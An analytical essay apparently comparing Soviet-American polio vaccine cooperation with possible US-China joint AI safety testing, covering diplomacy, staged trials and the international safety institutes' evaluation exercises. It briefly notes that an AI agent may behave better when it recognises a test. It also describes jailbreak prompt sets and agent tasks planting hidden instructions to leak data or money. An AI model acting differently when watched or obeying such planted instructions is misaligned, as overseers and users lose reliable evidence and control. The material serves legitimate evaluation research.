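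Competition seems most helpful when both sides want to impress somebody else by solving the same problem. Some of the competition over AI is of this kind. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, as Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), and presented it to developing countries as a way to share the technology. But the United States and China mostly compete to build the most capable models, and a joint safety test does little to help either do that.

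### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Official contact between the United States and China on AI risks is recent and has been irregular:

- **May 2024:** Officials from the two governments meet in Geneva. Later that year the governments agree on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons, but hold no further formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.
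- **May 2026:** Trump visits Beijing, and he and Xi agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent says that it could begin within four to eight weeks and will aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.
- **September 2026:** Bessent meets the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry calls this the first AI dialogue. After Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the governments announce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.
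- **10 November 2026:** Bessent says in a speech in New York that he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

The September agreement gave few details. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

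The American and Chinese governments used different names for the technology. The White House said both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI". The difference hardly matters in practice, but it suggests that each government was writing for its own public.

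The Shenzhen meeting seems to have produced little on testing. Bessent presented the agreement on human involvement in military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not list that agreement. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

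Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne mention an exchange of testing practices or a meeting of the dialogue that was due in November. Officials may have discussed both in private. But an official who wants to propose a joint test still has no published agreement to cite, only Bessent's statement of what he expected.

The rest of the relationship was also difficult. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics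 in Washington to strain relations further. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Objections in Washington and Beijing

The most prominent American sceptic is Trump himself. In September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). His main argument is that the United States could lose its lead if it adopts new restrictions. In Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

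Bessent answers that a few safeguards need not affect the competition. He told the New York audience that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. After Shenzhen, he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He also said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

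An exchange of testing methods fits this position fairly well, because it would not oblige anyone to slow down. A joint test is harder to fit, because if it found a serious danger in an American model, the company would face pressure to hold the model back, which Trump wants to avoid.

Other American critics worry about what China would gain from contact. The US government already restricts chip exports, and officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training models on the outputs of stronger ones. Former US officials reply that the United States would also learn from contact. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, says that talks show Americans where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans want to lose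 the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

That argument may win over a sceptic in Washington, but it would alarm anyone in Beijing who read it. Johnson's officials took a similar risk when they justified health aid as a weapon against communism. But vaccinating people in Africa and Asia did not give Americans access to Soviet secrets, whereas a joint test might well reveal weaknesses in Chinese models. Chinese officials therefore have more reason to worry about what Americans say to each other than Soviet officials did.

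The Chinese reservations that aisafetychina collected are the views of scholars who support talks, not official policy. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would accept an exchange of evaluation and red-teaming methods between the two sides, but only on equal terms. She says China would not join a risk assessment system that the United States had designed alone. She also warns against using security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and wants developing countries to help govern AI.

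Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, made a related complaint at the UN Security Council in September. Its foreign minister said that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls.

Supporters in Beijing answer these concerns by keeping the proposals small. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic". She prefers narrow projects where both countries clearly share the risk, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. She also appeals to self-interest, arguing that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack.

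A group at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, makes the more ambitious argument that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards effective AI governance. This could reassure officials who care about China's standing, but it is hard to reconcile with Cai's demand that governance should not be a club for a few powers.

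### What political cover exists today

| Form of cover | Polio and smallpox | AI testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support from leaders | Khrushchev's "peaceful coexistence"; Johnson's statement of May 1965 | Both presidents support a dialogue, but Trump rejects new guardrails |
| A standing agreement | Lacy-Zarubin exchanges from 1958 | The AI dialogue and incident channel, with no published agreement on joint tests |
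| A decision on security objections | The FBI and State Department approved the polio exchange despite the Pentagon's warning | No published decision that covers joint tests |
| Harm that the public can see | Paralysed children and smallpox rashes | Cyberattacks and fraud, often with a foreign culprit to blame |
| Freedom from close political attention | Middle-ranking officials ran the smallpox programme for about a decade | AI is a headline subject at summits, next to chips and tariffs |

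The most serious gap is probably the lack of a decision on security. Intelligence and defence officials will almost certainly object to a joint test, and will sometimes be right. Without a clear rule about who decides, a cautious official can let the proposal lapse.

The polio exchange suggests that each government could name an agency to hear objections to a joint test and then approve or refuse it. A written approval could list the people taking part and the material they may share, and expire after a year. Testers would know what they were allowed to do, and the officials who approved the test could show that they had considered the risks.

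Moving the work away from the presidents would also help. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw signs in the September agreements that the two governments wanted more contact between working-level officials. Such contact might make relations depend less on the friendship between Trump and Xi. But the smallpox officials were left alone for years partly because few politicians cared about their work. AI testers are unlikely to be left alone, especially if a summit goes badly or a new chip dispute begins.

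Companies could provide some of the missing support. At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that countries begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to check each other's commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. An official can defend a joint test more easily if the companies whose models would be tested want it. But Roytburg points out that a few rich companies could meet such safety rules more easily than others, so opponents can accuse them of protecting their own business.

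AI has no obvious equivalent of the paralysed child, whom people in both countries wanted to protect. A cyberattack can weaken the case for cooperation, because politicians may blame the rival for it. Fraud is a better candidate because its victims are ordinary people in both countries, and the two governments already work together against telephone and online fraud. According to Xinhua, Xi said in Shenzhen that this work had produced good results and could go further. Officials could therefore present a test of whether AI models help fraudsters as an extension of police cooperation that both leaders have accepted, without first winning an argument about AI regulation.

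## How the Sabin vaccine was shared and tested in the Soviet Union

Once Sabin had permission to work with Soviet colleagues, he mainly needed them to provide people to vaccinate. He had begun with 30 prisoners in Chillicothe, Ohio, who received a fee and slightly shorter sentences. By March 1957 he could tell Chumakov about good results in 100 adult volunteers, and he planned to vaccinate his wife, his daughters and the neighbours' children next. *Trial Risks, Scientific Competition and Politicization* (Smirnova, 2023) reconstructs these steps from Sabin's letters and Soviet health ministry files. Tests on a few hundred volunteers could show that the vaccine produced antibodies and did not often cause harm, but not that it was safe for millions of children.

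A large American trial of Sabin's vaccine had become almost impossible. The Cutter accident of 1955, in which live virus survived in Salk's vaccine, had made Americans suspicious of polio vaccines and led to stricter regulation. Sabin's vaccine, which contained live virus on purpose, was bound to meet more doubt. Salk's vaccine was also widely used, so many American children already had antibodies. Because such children are unlikely to get polio, researchers learn little from them about whether a new vaccine protects people or can paralyse them.

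Sabin gave another reason in public. The virus in vaccinated people's stools was more virulent than the virus they had swallowed, and researchers would need extensive tests to find out how dangerous it was to others. American officials already had a satisfactory vaccine and little reason to take that risk.

Sabin's competitors also tested their vaccines abroad. Vargha cites a WHO count of at least fifteen countries that had held trials of live polio vaccines by 1959. Koprowski's trial in the Belgian Congo and Ruanda-Urundi covered 244,596 people, and Singapore's government gave one type of Sabin's vaccine to almost 200,000 children during a 1958 epidemic. The Soviet trial became much larger than either.

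### What crossed the border

The exchange between Sabin and the Soviet virologists included several kinds of material:

- **Virus strains:** Sabin sent his weakened strains to Smorodintsev in Leningrad and to Chumakov in Moscow. There are three types of poliovirus, and immunity to one does not protect against the others, so a complete vaccine needed a strain of each.
- **Finished vaccine:** Chumakov asked for "the greatest possible amount", and Sabin sent enough for 300,000 children.
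- **Methods:** The two sides shared ways of producing and testing the vaccine.
- **Papers and results:** Sabin and his colleagues in eastern Europe exchanged drafts and specimens, and he heard about their results before publication.

The strains were the most valuable item because a laboratory could use them as seed virus to grow as much vaccine as it needed. *History of Development of the Live Poliomyelitis Vaccine from Sabin Attenuated Strains* (Lashkevich, 2013) describes how Chumakov's institute did this. The institute had made Salk's killed vaccine since 1956, which also begins with growing live poliovirus in large quantities. The staff adapted the main steps, followed Sabin's recommendations, and produced several experimental lots in 1959. They strictly limited how many times the virus could multiply between the seed and the finished vaccine, because it might change each time.

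After that, the Soviet side could continue without Sabin. It supplied Hungary with 2.5 million doses, and Czechoslovakia made its own vaccine from his strains.

Sabin also lost control of how others described his work. In June 1959 an article in the newspaper *Izvestia* blamed the "wolf laws of capitalism" for the lack of American trials and could leave readers thinking Smorodintsev had created the vaccine. American papers reprinted it, which made it look as if Sabin had criticised his own country in Moscow. He telegraphed Smorodintsev and Chumakov to ask for a correction. Chumakov replied within days that he had made a statement to the press, and a Soviet delegation later apologised at a WHO session.

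Sending a seed strain was much like sending model weights, because the recipient could make unlimited copies and the sender could not take them back. Sabin accepted this because he wanted people to copy the vaccine. AI companies that keep their weights private do so largely to prevent copying, so a joint test of their models would need a different arrangement.

### From 67 children to 77 million

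Smorodintsev received permission in April 1957 to try the vaccine in closed institutions in Leningrad, mainly orphanages, where the virus would be less likely to escape if it regained its strength. He began with 67 children. Vargha gives the next groups as 150, then 2,010, and finally 20,000 in 1958.

His team also ran a test that did not depend on large numbers. They followed the virus as it passed through the intestines of ten non-immune children in succession, and measured its virulence along the way. According to Lashkevich, the virulence went up and down at random. This was some evidence that the virus would not become steadily more dangerous as it spread from child to child.

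In August 1958 a health ministry committee discussed larger trials. Smorodintsev had applied to vaccinate 20,000 people and Chumakov 100,000. The virologist N.A. Zeitlenok, who supported the trials, wanted to be sure that the virus could not regain its virulence and spread out of control. The neurologist M.B. Zucker worried about cities without sewers. Smorodintsev and Chumakov took personal responsibility for anything that went wrong, and could have lost their freedom as well as their careers.

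Others wanted to move more slowly. In October O.V. Baroyan, an epidemiologist assigned to the trials, proposed vaccinating only 20,000 people, in two cities that had limited contact with the rest of the country. Chumakov called his opponents "cowards and pseudo-specialists" in a letter to Sabin. Chumakov's son told Scientific American that his father finally bypassed the health ministry by telephoning Anastas Mikoyan, a senior member of the Soviet leadership. Mikoyan asked whether Chumakov was sure the vaccine was safe, and told him to go ahead.

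Smirnova found that the trial's organisers had planned to vaccinate 100,000 people but reached more than 500,000 in the first four months and over two million by May 1959. By the end of the year, the total had reached about 15 million people in fourteen republics. On 16 December, the health minister ordered vaccination for everyone between two months and 20 years old, and about 77 million people received the vaccine in 1960.

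About 95% of people took the vaccine in sweets. They each took four sweets, a month apart. The first three each contained one type of the virus, and the last contained all three. N.Z. Press Association's *Oral Polio Vaccine* reported that Chumakov ate some of the sweets in front of 700 polio experts in Copenhagen in July 1960.

The early steps were fairly cautious, with each group at most about 13 times as large as the one before, but the total for 1959 was 750 times the size of Smorodintsev's group of 20,000. Before they had finished assessing the trial, officials were replacing it with a vaccination campaign. As late as October 1959, a health official in the Russian republic told local stations not to use the vaccine because the trials were incomplete.

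### How well the vaccine worked

Lashkevich reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had about 1,000 polio cases a year before vaccination, and fewer than 20 in the third quarter of 1959. The second figure covers only three months, but those were the months when polio was usually at its worst. In other regions, cases fell to between a third and a fifth of their previous level.

*Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union*, by Chumakov and his colleagues, reports that cases fell sharply in regions that had used the live vaccine, and that the usual rise in summer and autumn did not happen there in 1960. In regions that had used Salk's vaccine between 1958 and 1960, epidemics continued much as before. The paper also gives data on antibodies, on how long people carried the vaccine virus, and on how it spread to their contacts. According to UC Libraries' *The Albert B.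 Sabin Digitization Project* (2011), Chumakov told a conference in Washington in June 1960 that over 90% of Muscovites under 20 had received the vaccine, and that it produced antibodies sooner and for longer than the best killed vaccines.

The main weakness is that no group received a placebo. Lashkevich, who worked at Chumakov's institute, says the proof came from the fall in cases, not from a planned comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Polio cases could fall without a vaccine, as they did in the United States in 1932. Regions that used different vaccines may also have differed in other ways, such as sanitation or existing immunity.

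The Soviet-made Salk vaccine may also have been of poor quality. In early 1958 a ministry commission found that Chumakov's institute lacked reliable water and electricity at its production site, and inspectors reported live virus in a batch that should have contained none. Chumakov disputed this, and repeat tests found no problem. Still, some of the live vaccine's advantage might have come from faults in Soviet production of the killed Salk vaccine.

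Even so, the live vaccine very likely worked. Cases fell in many regions at once, and Czechoslovakia had no confirmed polio in the first two epidemic seasons after its own campaign began. The evidence on safety was much weaker because the harm people feared was rare.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

If a vaccine paralyses a fraction *p* of the people who take it, the chance that nobody is paralysed among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance is 5% when *np* is about 3. So if no cases occur among *n* people, the highest risk still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper limit on the risk, and statisticians call the formula the rule of three.

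The table applies the rule to the Soviet trial, assuming that nobody was harmed. Its last column uses a rate that researchers established much later. Lashkevich cites a Russian study that found 73 cases of vaccine-caused paralysis among 9.83 million vaccinated infants between 1998 and 2005, or about 1 in 135,000.

| People vaccinated | Upper limit on the risk if there were no cases | Cases to expect at 1 in 135,000 |
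|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1 in 22 | 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1 in 50 | 0.001 |
| 2,010 | 1 in 670 | 0.015 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 0.15 |
| 15 million | 1 in 5 million | 111 |

Smorodintsev's 20,000 children were therefore far too few. If the true risk was 1 in 135,000, he had about an 86% chance of seeing no cases. He would have needed about 400,000 children to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The last row has a different problem. Lashkevich reports that nobody developed vaccine-caused polio within a month of vaccination in 1959. If this is literally true, the risk was probably below 1 in 5 million, but the later Russian rate is 37 times that limit.

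Part of the explanation is that most of the 15 million were at very little risk. In the autumn of 1959, Smorodintsev told American public health experts that almost 12 million children had received the vaccine, an estimated 2.5 million of them susceptible to polio. Time's *Man v. Viruses* reported that the rest "served as a check on the vaccine's safety", but they were a weak check because a child who is already immune is very unlikely to be paralysed. Counting only the 2.5 million raises the upper limit on the risk to about 1 in 830,000, but the later rate would still have produced 18 or 19 cases among them.

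Older children may have been less vulnerable than the infants in the later study. The worldwide estimate of 1 case in 2.7 million doses is also much lower than the Russian figure. But even at that rate, five or six cases would be expected if 15 million people took one dose each, and most were supposed to take four.

Doctors most likely saw some cases of paralysis caused by the vaccine and did not recognise them. The Soviet Union had between 17,000 and 22,000 polio cases a year from 1955 to 1958, and a child paralysed by the vaccine looked the same as a child paralysed by the ordinary virus. Soviet doctors first described vaccine-caused cases in 1962. Before that, researchers usually blamed other viruses when a child was paralysed after vaccination. Laboratories can now tell where a virus came from by reading its genetic sequence, but nobody could do this in 1959.

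At least one case of paralysis in the Leningrad trial may have been caused by the vaccine. In July 1958 George Dick, a virologist in Belfast, wrote to Sabin that Smorodintsev had told him about a paralysed child. Smorodintsev thought the child might have brought the virus from outside, having entered the orphanage only five days before vaccination. He may have been right, but at ministry meetings he said that the vaccine was safe, and Smirnova suggests that official recognition of the case might have ended the trials.

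About 1,200 children had taken part by then. The upper limit on the risk would be 1 in 400 with no cases and about 1 in 250 with one. These limits are fairly close, so the case would have been weak evidence against the vaccine. It mattered more that the man running the trial could decide whether to count it.

The short follow-up further weakened the safety figures. A vaccinated child could shed the virus for weeks and infect other people. Those people might fall ill after the month of follow-up ended, and nobody had counted them among the vaccinated. WHO's inspector, Dorothy Horstmann, was satisfied with how Soviet doctors monitored polio cases, but noted that little time had passed and that many subjects had already received Salk's vaccine.

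### Consent

The first Soviet test subjects were children in institutions, who could not refuse. In March 1957 the Academy of Medical Sciences also asked the health minister for 500 to 1,000 people with intellectual disabilities to be test subjects. Smorodintsev later said there was no point in testing adults because their intestines are less susceptible to the virus. Smirnova could not establish whether anyone carried out the plan.

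American practice was not clearly better. Sabin had tested his vaccine on prisoners, and Koprowski had given his to mentally disabled children in a New York institution in 1950. Several researchers vaccinated their own relatives, including Chumakov's children and Smorodintsev's granddaughter. This showed that they believed in the vaccine, but it did not give other children a choice about taking part.

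Smirnova found no sign in the archives that the Soviet public resisted the mass trials. That is weak evidence of consent, since people had few safe ways to object and officials had little reason to record objections. The vaccine's success ended most discussion of whether people had consented.

### The encephalitis trial of 1961

Chumakov's institute soon showed that it could run a much better trial when it tested a new vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a viral brain infection that people usually catch from tick bites in the forest. The existing Soviet vaccine, made from the brains of infected mice, often caused bad reactions. The institute developed the new one in chicken embryo cells, and *Arbovirology and Cold War Collaborations* (Mazanik, 2023) describes how the institute tested it.

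After checking for antibodies in 42 volunteers, the researchers began a four-year field trial in 1961. They gave the new vaccine to 26,000 people and the old one to 52,000, and left 115,000 unvaccinated. Some people spend more time in the forest than others, so 95,500 participants filled in questionnaires about their travel, forest visits and tick bites. The researchers used a computer to estimate each person's exposure. The epidemiologists in the field did not know who had received which vaccine, and a special committee received the vaccination records only after the tick season.

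The new vaccine was safer and more effective than the old one. But it protected people less well in ordinary life than the tests on volunteers had suggested, and people who missed some of their injections often fell ill. Researchers could easily have overlooked these problems in a vaccination campaign without a control group.

American and Czechoslovak scientists worked with Chumakov's team on the trials. Jacob Brody of the US National Institutes of Health spent six months at the institute in 1962.

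The polio researchers had some excuse for not doing the same. Encephalitis does not normally spread from person to person, and the new vaccine against it contained killed virus, so vaccinating one villager did not immunise the neighbours. Sabin's vaccine virus spread to unvaccinated children, so a comparison group in the same town would have become partly immune. The organisers could have compared whole towns chosen at random, but that would have meant leaving some towns without the vaccine for at least one season during a severe epidemic.

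A trial can have a comparison group and still be unethical. Soviet researchers used a comparison group when they tested the first encephalitis vaccine in 1939, and they reported 2 cases among 925 vaccinated people and 27 cases, with 7 deaths, among 1,185 others. A member of the expedition wrote in 2001 that the subjects were prisoners in forced-labour camps.

### Enlarging an AI test in stages

AI testers could also begin with a few cases and expand. To test whether an AI agent leaks private data, they could start with invented mailboxes on an isolated computer, then let a few hundred volunteers use the agent for unimportant work, then tens of thousands, before the company released it to everyone. Before each stage, they would write down what counts as a leak, who decides doubtful cases, how long to wait, and what result would stop the expansion. The Soviet organisers planned how many people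 to vaccinate, but nothing made them stop at that number.

The rule of three gives the size of each stage. To show with 95% confidence that the agent leaks in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, testers need 300,000 tasks without a leak. A computer can run that many quickly, but several things make the real evidence weaker than the number suggests:

- Only tasks where a leak is possible should count. If a fifth of the mailboxes contain anything confidential, 300,000 tasks are worth 60,000, and the limit becomes 1 in 20,000.
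- Testers will miss some leaks. If their checks catch only half, the limit doubles again, to 1 in 10,000.
- The tasks have to vary. Running the same ten mailboxes 30,000 times each reveals little about other mailboxes.
- The agent may behave better when it recognises a test, which is a good reason to include a stage with real users.

A test on real users may harm them. The volunteers and the colleagues whose messages are in their mailboxes should know that they are part of it.

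Testers could easily add a comparison group. They could assign the same tasks at random to the new agent, the old one and human assistants, and have people check the results without knowing who did the work. This would resemble the design of the encephalitis trial and show whether the new agent is any worse than what offices already use.

The rule does not work for deliberate attacks, because it assumes that future cases resemble the ones in the test. If one request in a million makes a model help with fraud, ordinary users will almost never find it, but a criminal who does can use it every day. Red-teaming is a better way to look for such weaknesses, although it can't produce a reliable failure rate.

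Frequent new versions also make AI models difficult to test. Vaccine makers still use Sabin's strains, and Lashkevich considers improved ones unrealistic because researchers would have to compare them with the originals in very large groups of non-immune children. AI developers may change a model every few months, and test results apply only to the version tested. Testers can easily repeat the computer runs, but a stage with real users takes time, and a company racing its competitors will want to skip it.

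Introducing a vaccine or an AI model in stages is useful only if people can still withdraw it. Soviet officials kept some production of Salk's vaccine going in 1959, in case the live one failed. An AI company can likewise keep its old model available in case it has to withdraw the new one. It can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, so for an open model every stage has to come before publication.

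## Giving testers access and running the same AI test in several countries

An AI company can let outsiders test its model without giving them a copy, whereas Sabin could not take back the virus strains he had shared. The company can also decide how much of the model testers see. The form of access determines what testers can find and what a rival could take from a joint test.

### Four forms of access

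| Form of access | What testers can find | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface: testers send requests over the internet, as customers do | How the model and its safeguards behave in ordinary use | The model's answers, which a rival can use as training data |
| Interface with fewer safeguards: the developer switches off some filters that block harmful requests and answers | What the model does when someone gets past the filters | Harmful answers as well as ordinary ones |
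| Supervised access on the developer's site: testers use the developer's computers while its staff watch | How the model works internally, and how unreleased versions behave | Details of the model's design and the company's security |
| Model weights: testers run their own copy | Almost anything about the model, including what it does after further training | The whole model, permanently |

Developers who keep a model's weights can usually see the questions that testers ask. An American institute that tested a Chinese company's model with questions about growing viruses would therefore show the company what it was worried about. If the company handed over the weights, the institute could keep its questions private, but the company couldn't get the model back. Models that are already public avoid this trade-off.

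Switching off the filters doesn't remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. To learn what a determined criminal could get out of a model, testers need either a version without that training or the model's weights and the means to retrain it.

American companies have given friendly governments fairly close access to their models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* describes agreements to give the American institute early access to major new models. The American and British institutes began testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it, and shared results in November 2024. They ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). British government researchers also look for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, as UK AISI's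 *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains.

These arrangements require more trust than American companies have in Chinese testers. Most of the larger international exercises have avoided the problem by using models whose weights anyone can download.

### The international network

Government testers launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member, and no Chinese institute has taken part in any of the network's three joint exercises.

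| | First exercise (2024) | Second exercise (2025) | Third exercise (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea | The same nine as in the second |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed models, both open and closed |
| Tasks | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests; hacking | Data leaks and fraud by AI agents; hacking |
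| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Scoring | Answer keys | An AI judge and human reviewers | Two AI judges and human reviewers for leaks and fraud; task success for hacking |

### One model with three scores

In the first exercise, the three institutes tested Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They wanted to know whether three teams could get the same result. They expected to learn little about Llama itself, since models already did very well on some of these questions.

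At first, the same test of school mathematics problems gave different scores in each country: 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings: how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how much the model could write before the software stopped it. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

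The teams deliberately used different methods to test the model's reading comprehension. The Americans spent extra time improving their instructions and had the model reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7%. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5% in Singapore and 73.3% in Britain. All three figures were useful because a skilled user can get more out of a model than a casual one.

A six-point gap between American and Chinese testers' results could easily look like cheating. The three allies resolved their own gap because they were willing to show each other everything, and rivals may not be. The institutes also suggested that partners write down their methods before testing, which would help rivals even more than allies.

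### Harmful requests in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). Members produced more than 6,000 translations, but for some languages they translated only part of the set.

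A separate AI model marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable. People who knew the language then reviewed the responses, and their verdict counted if they disagreed with the AI's. On average, one tested model gave acceptable responses 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%.

Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Jailbreaking was the worst category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. But on privacy, the English results were below the best non-English results, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

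The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. They disagreed most often when the model gave a warning and then helped anyway. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model explained what the test required and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought the response encouraged the test.

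Human reviewers had difficulties too. A prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was supposed to test whether a model respects copyright, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. American and Chinese testers would face many such legal differences. They could avoid some by writing rules for an imaginary company and testing whether the model follows those rules.

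The network also tested Mistral Large on hacking, using more than 130,000 prompts and 40 longer tasks. This time the members agreed on their prompting methods before they began. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the review faster than in the first exercise.

### AI agents, data leaks and fraud

The third exercise is closest to the joint test that the United States and China might run first, because part of it measured whether AI agents leak private information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that Singapore led this part, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not send real money or messages. There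 were three kinds of task:

- **Malicious requests:** A user asks the agent to find a fake passport, for example. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
- **Harmless requests with a hidden attack:** The agent opens a file that tells it to send private data or money to a stranger. It passes if it does not carry out this instruction, but fails if it refuses the user's original request.
- **Harmless requests that are easy to handle badly:** A user asks the agent to post some messages from a file, and one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks what to do.

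The larger, closed-weight model passed about 46% of tasks on average, with results ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model averaged 23%, with a range from 14% to 35%. The overall pass rate in English was about 40%, slightly higher than in other languages, but only the larger model did better in English.

These rates are much lower than those for conversation. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the best results for any group of agent tasks at 60-70%, compared with about 99% in the second exercise. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

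An agent could fail a task by doing harm, refusing a harmless request or being unable to use a tool, so a pass rate of 40% doesn't mean that the agents did harm in the other 60% of tasks. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some of the tools were faulty, and translators sometimes changed a name in a task without changing it in the matching tool. A test for rivals should report harm, needless refusals and technical failures separately, or each side can blame its bad results on the tools.

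The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a result near 40% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in either direction from chance alone, and each model tried each task only once in each language. The hacking tests suggest that a single attempt can be misleading. Two models tried each of 79 tasks from the InterCode benchmark ten times. One model both succeeded and failed on 39 of the tasks, and the other on 45.

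### The trouble with AI judges

Two AI models judged the agents' work on leaks and fraud. They disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on average, and much more often in some languages. Errors this common can make a score almost useless. If people pass 46% of an agent's runs and a judge disagrees with them on 23% of the runs, the judge's pass rate could be anywhere from 23% to 69%.

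The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, the agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Human reviewers counted this as a failure, but some judges didn't because the agent hadn't finished.

Mandarin was an exception, since both judges were stricter than the human reviewers. No Chinese institute took part, so the network had no Chinese view on whether the judges or the reviewers were right. Chinese participation would improve the evidence here, apart from any diplomatic value.

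Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office also ran hacking tests on two open models. They varied the conditions to see which ones mattered:

- Doubling the amount of text that a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes.
- Removing a single tool made no significant difference.
- Making the model's output more random hurt one model and barely affected the other.

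Seah and colleagues name Model E as the one that got worse with more randomness, but UK AISI's summary names Model F. This is presumably a slip, and harmless among allies, but between rivals a mistake like this in a published result could start an argument about manipulation. Both sides should therefore check the summary as well as the data.

### One test built twice

Singapore and South Korea followed up with a smaller and better designed test of data leaks, reported in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes twelve ordinary office and personal tasks with no attacker involved. In one task, an assistant had to send meeting notes to a business partner without revealing that its own company was thinking of suing the partner.

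Each institute wrote six of the tasks and built its own software to run all twelve. Both tested the same three models, with ten runs per task, and used the same AI judge and criteria. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
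|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

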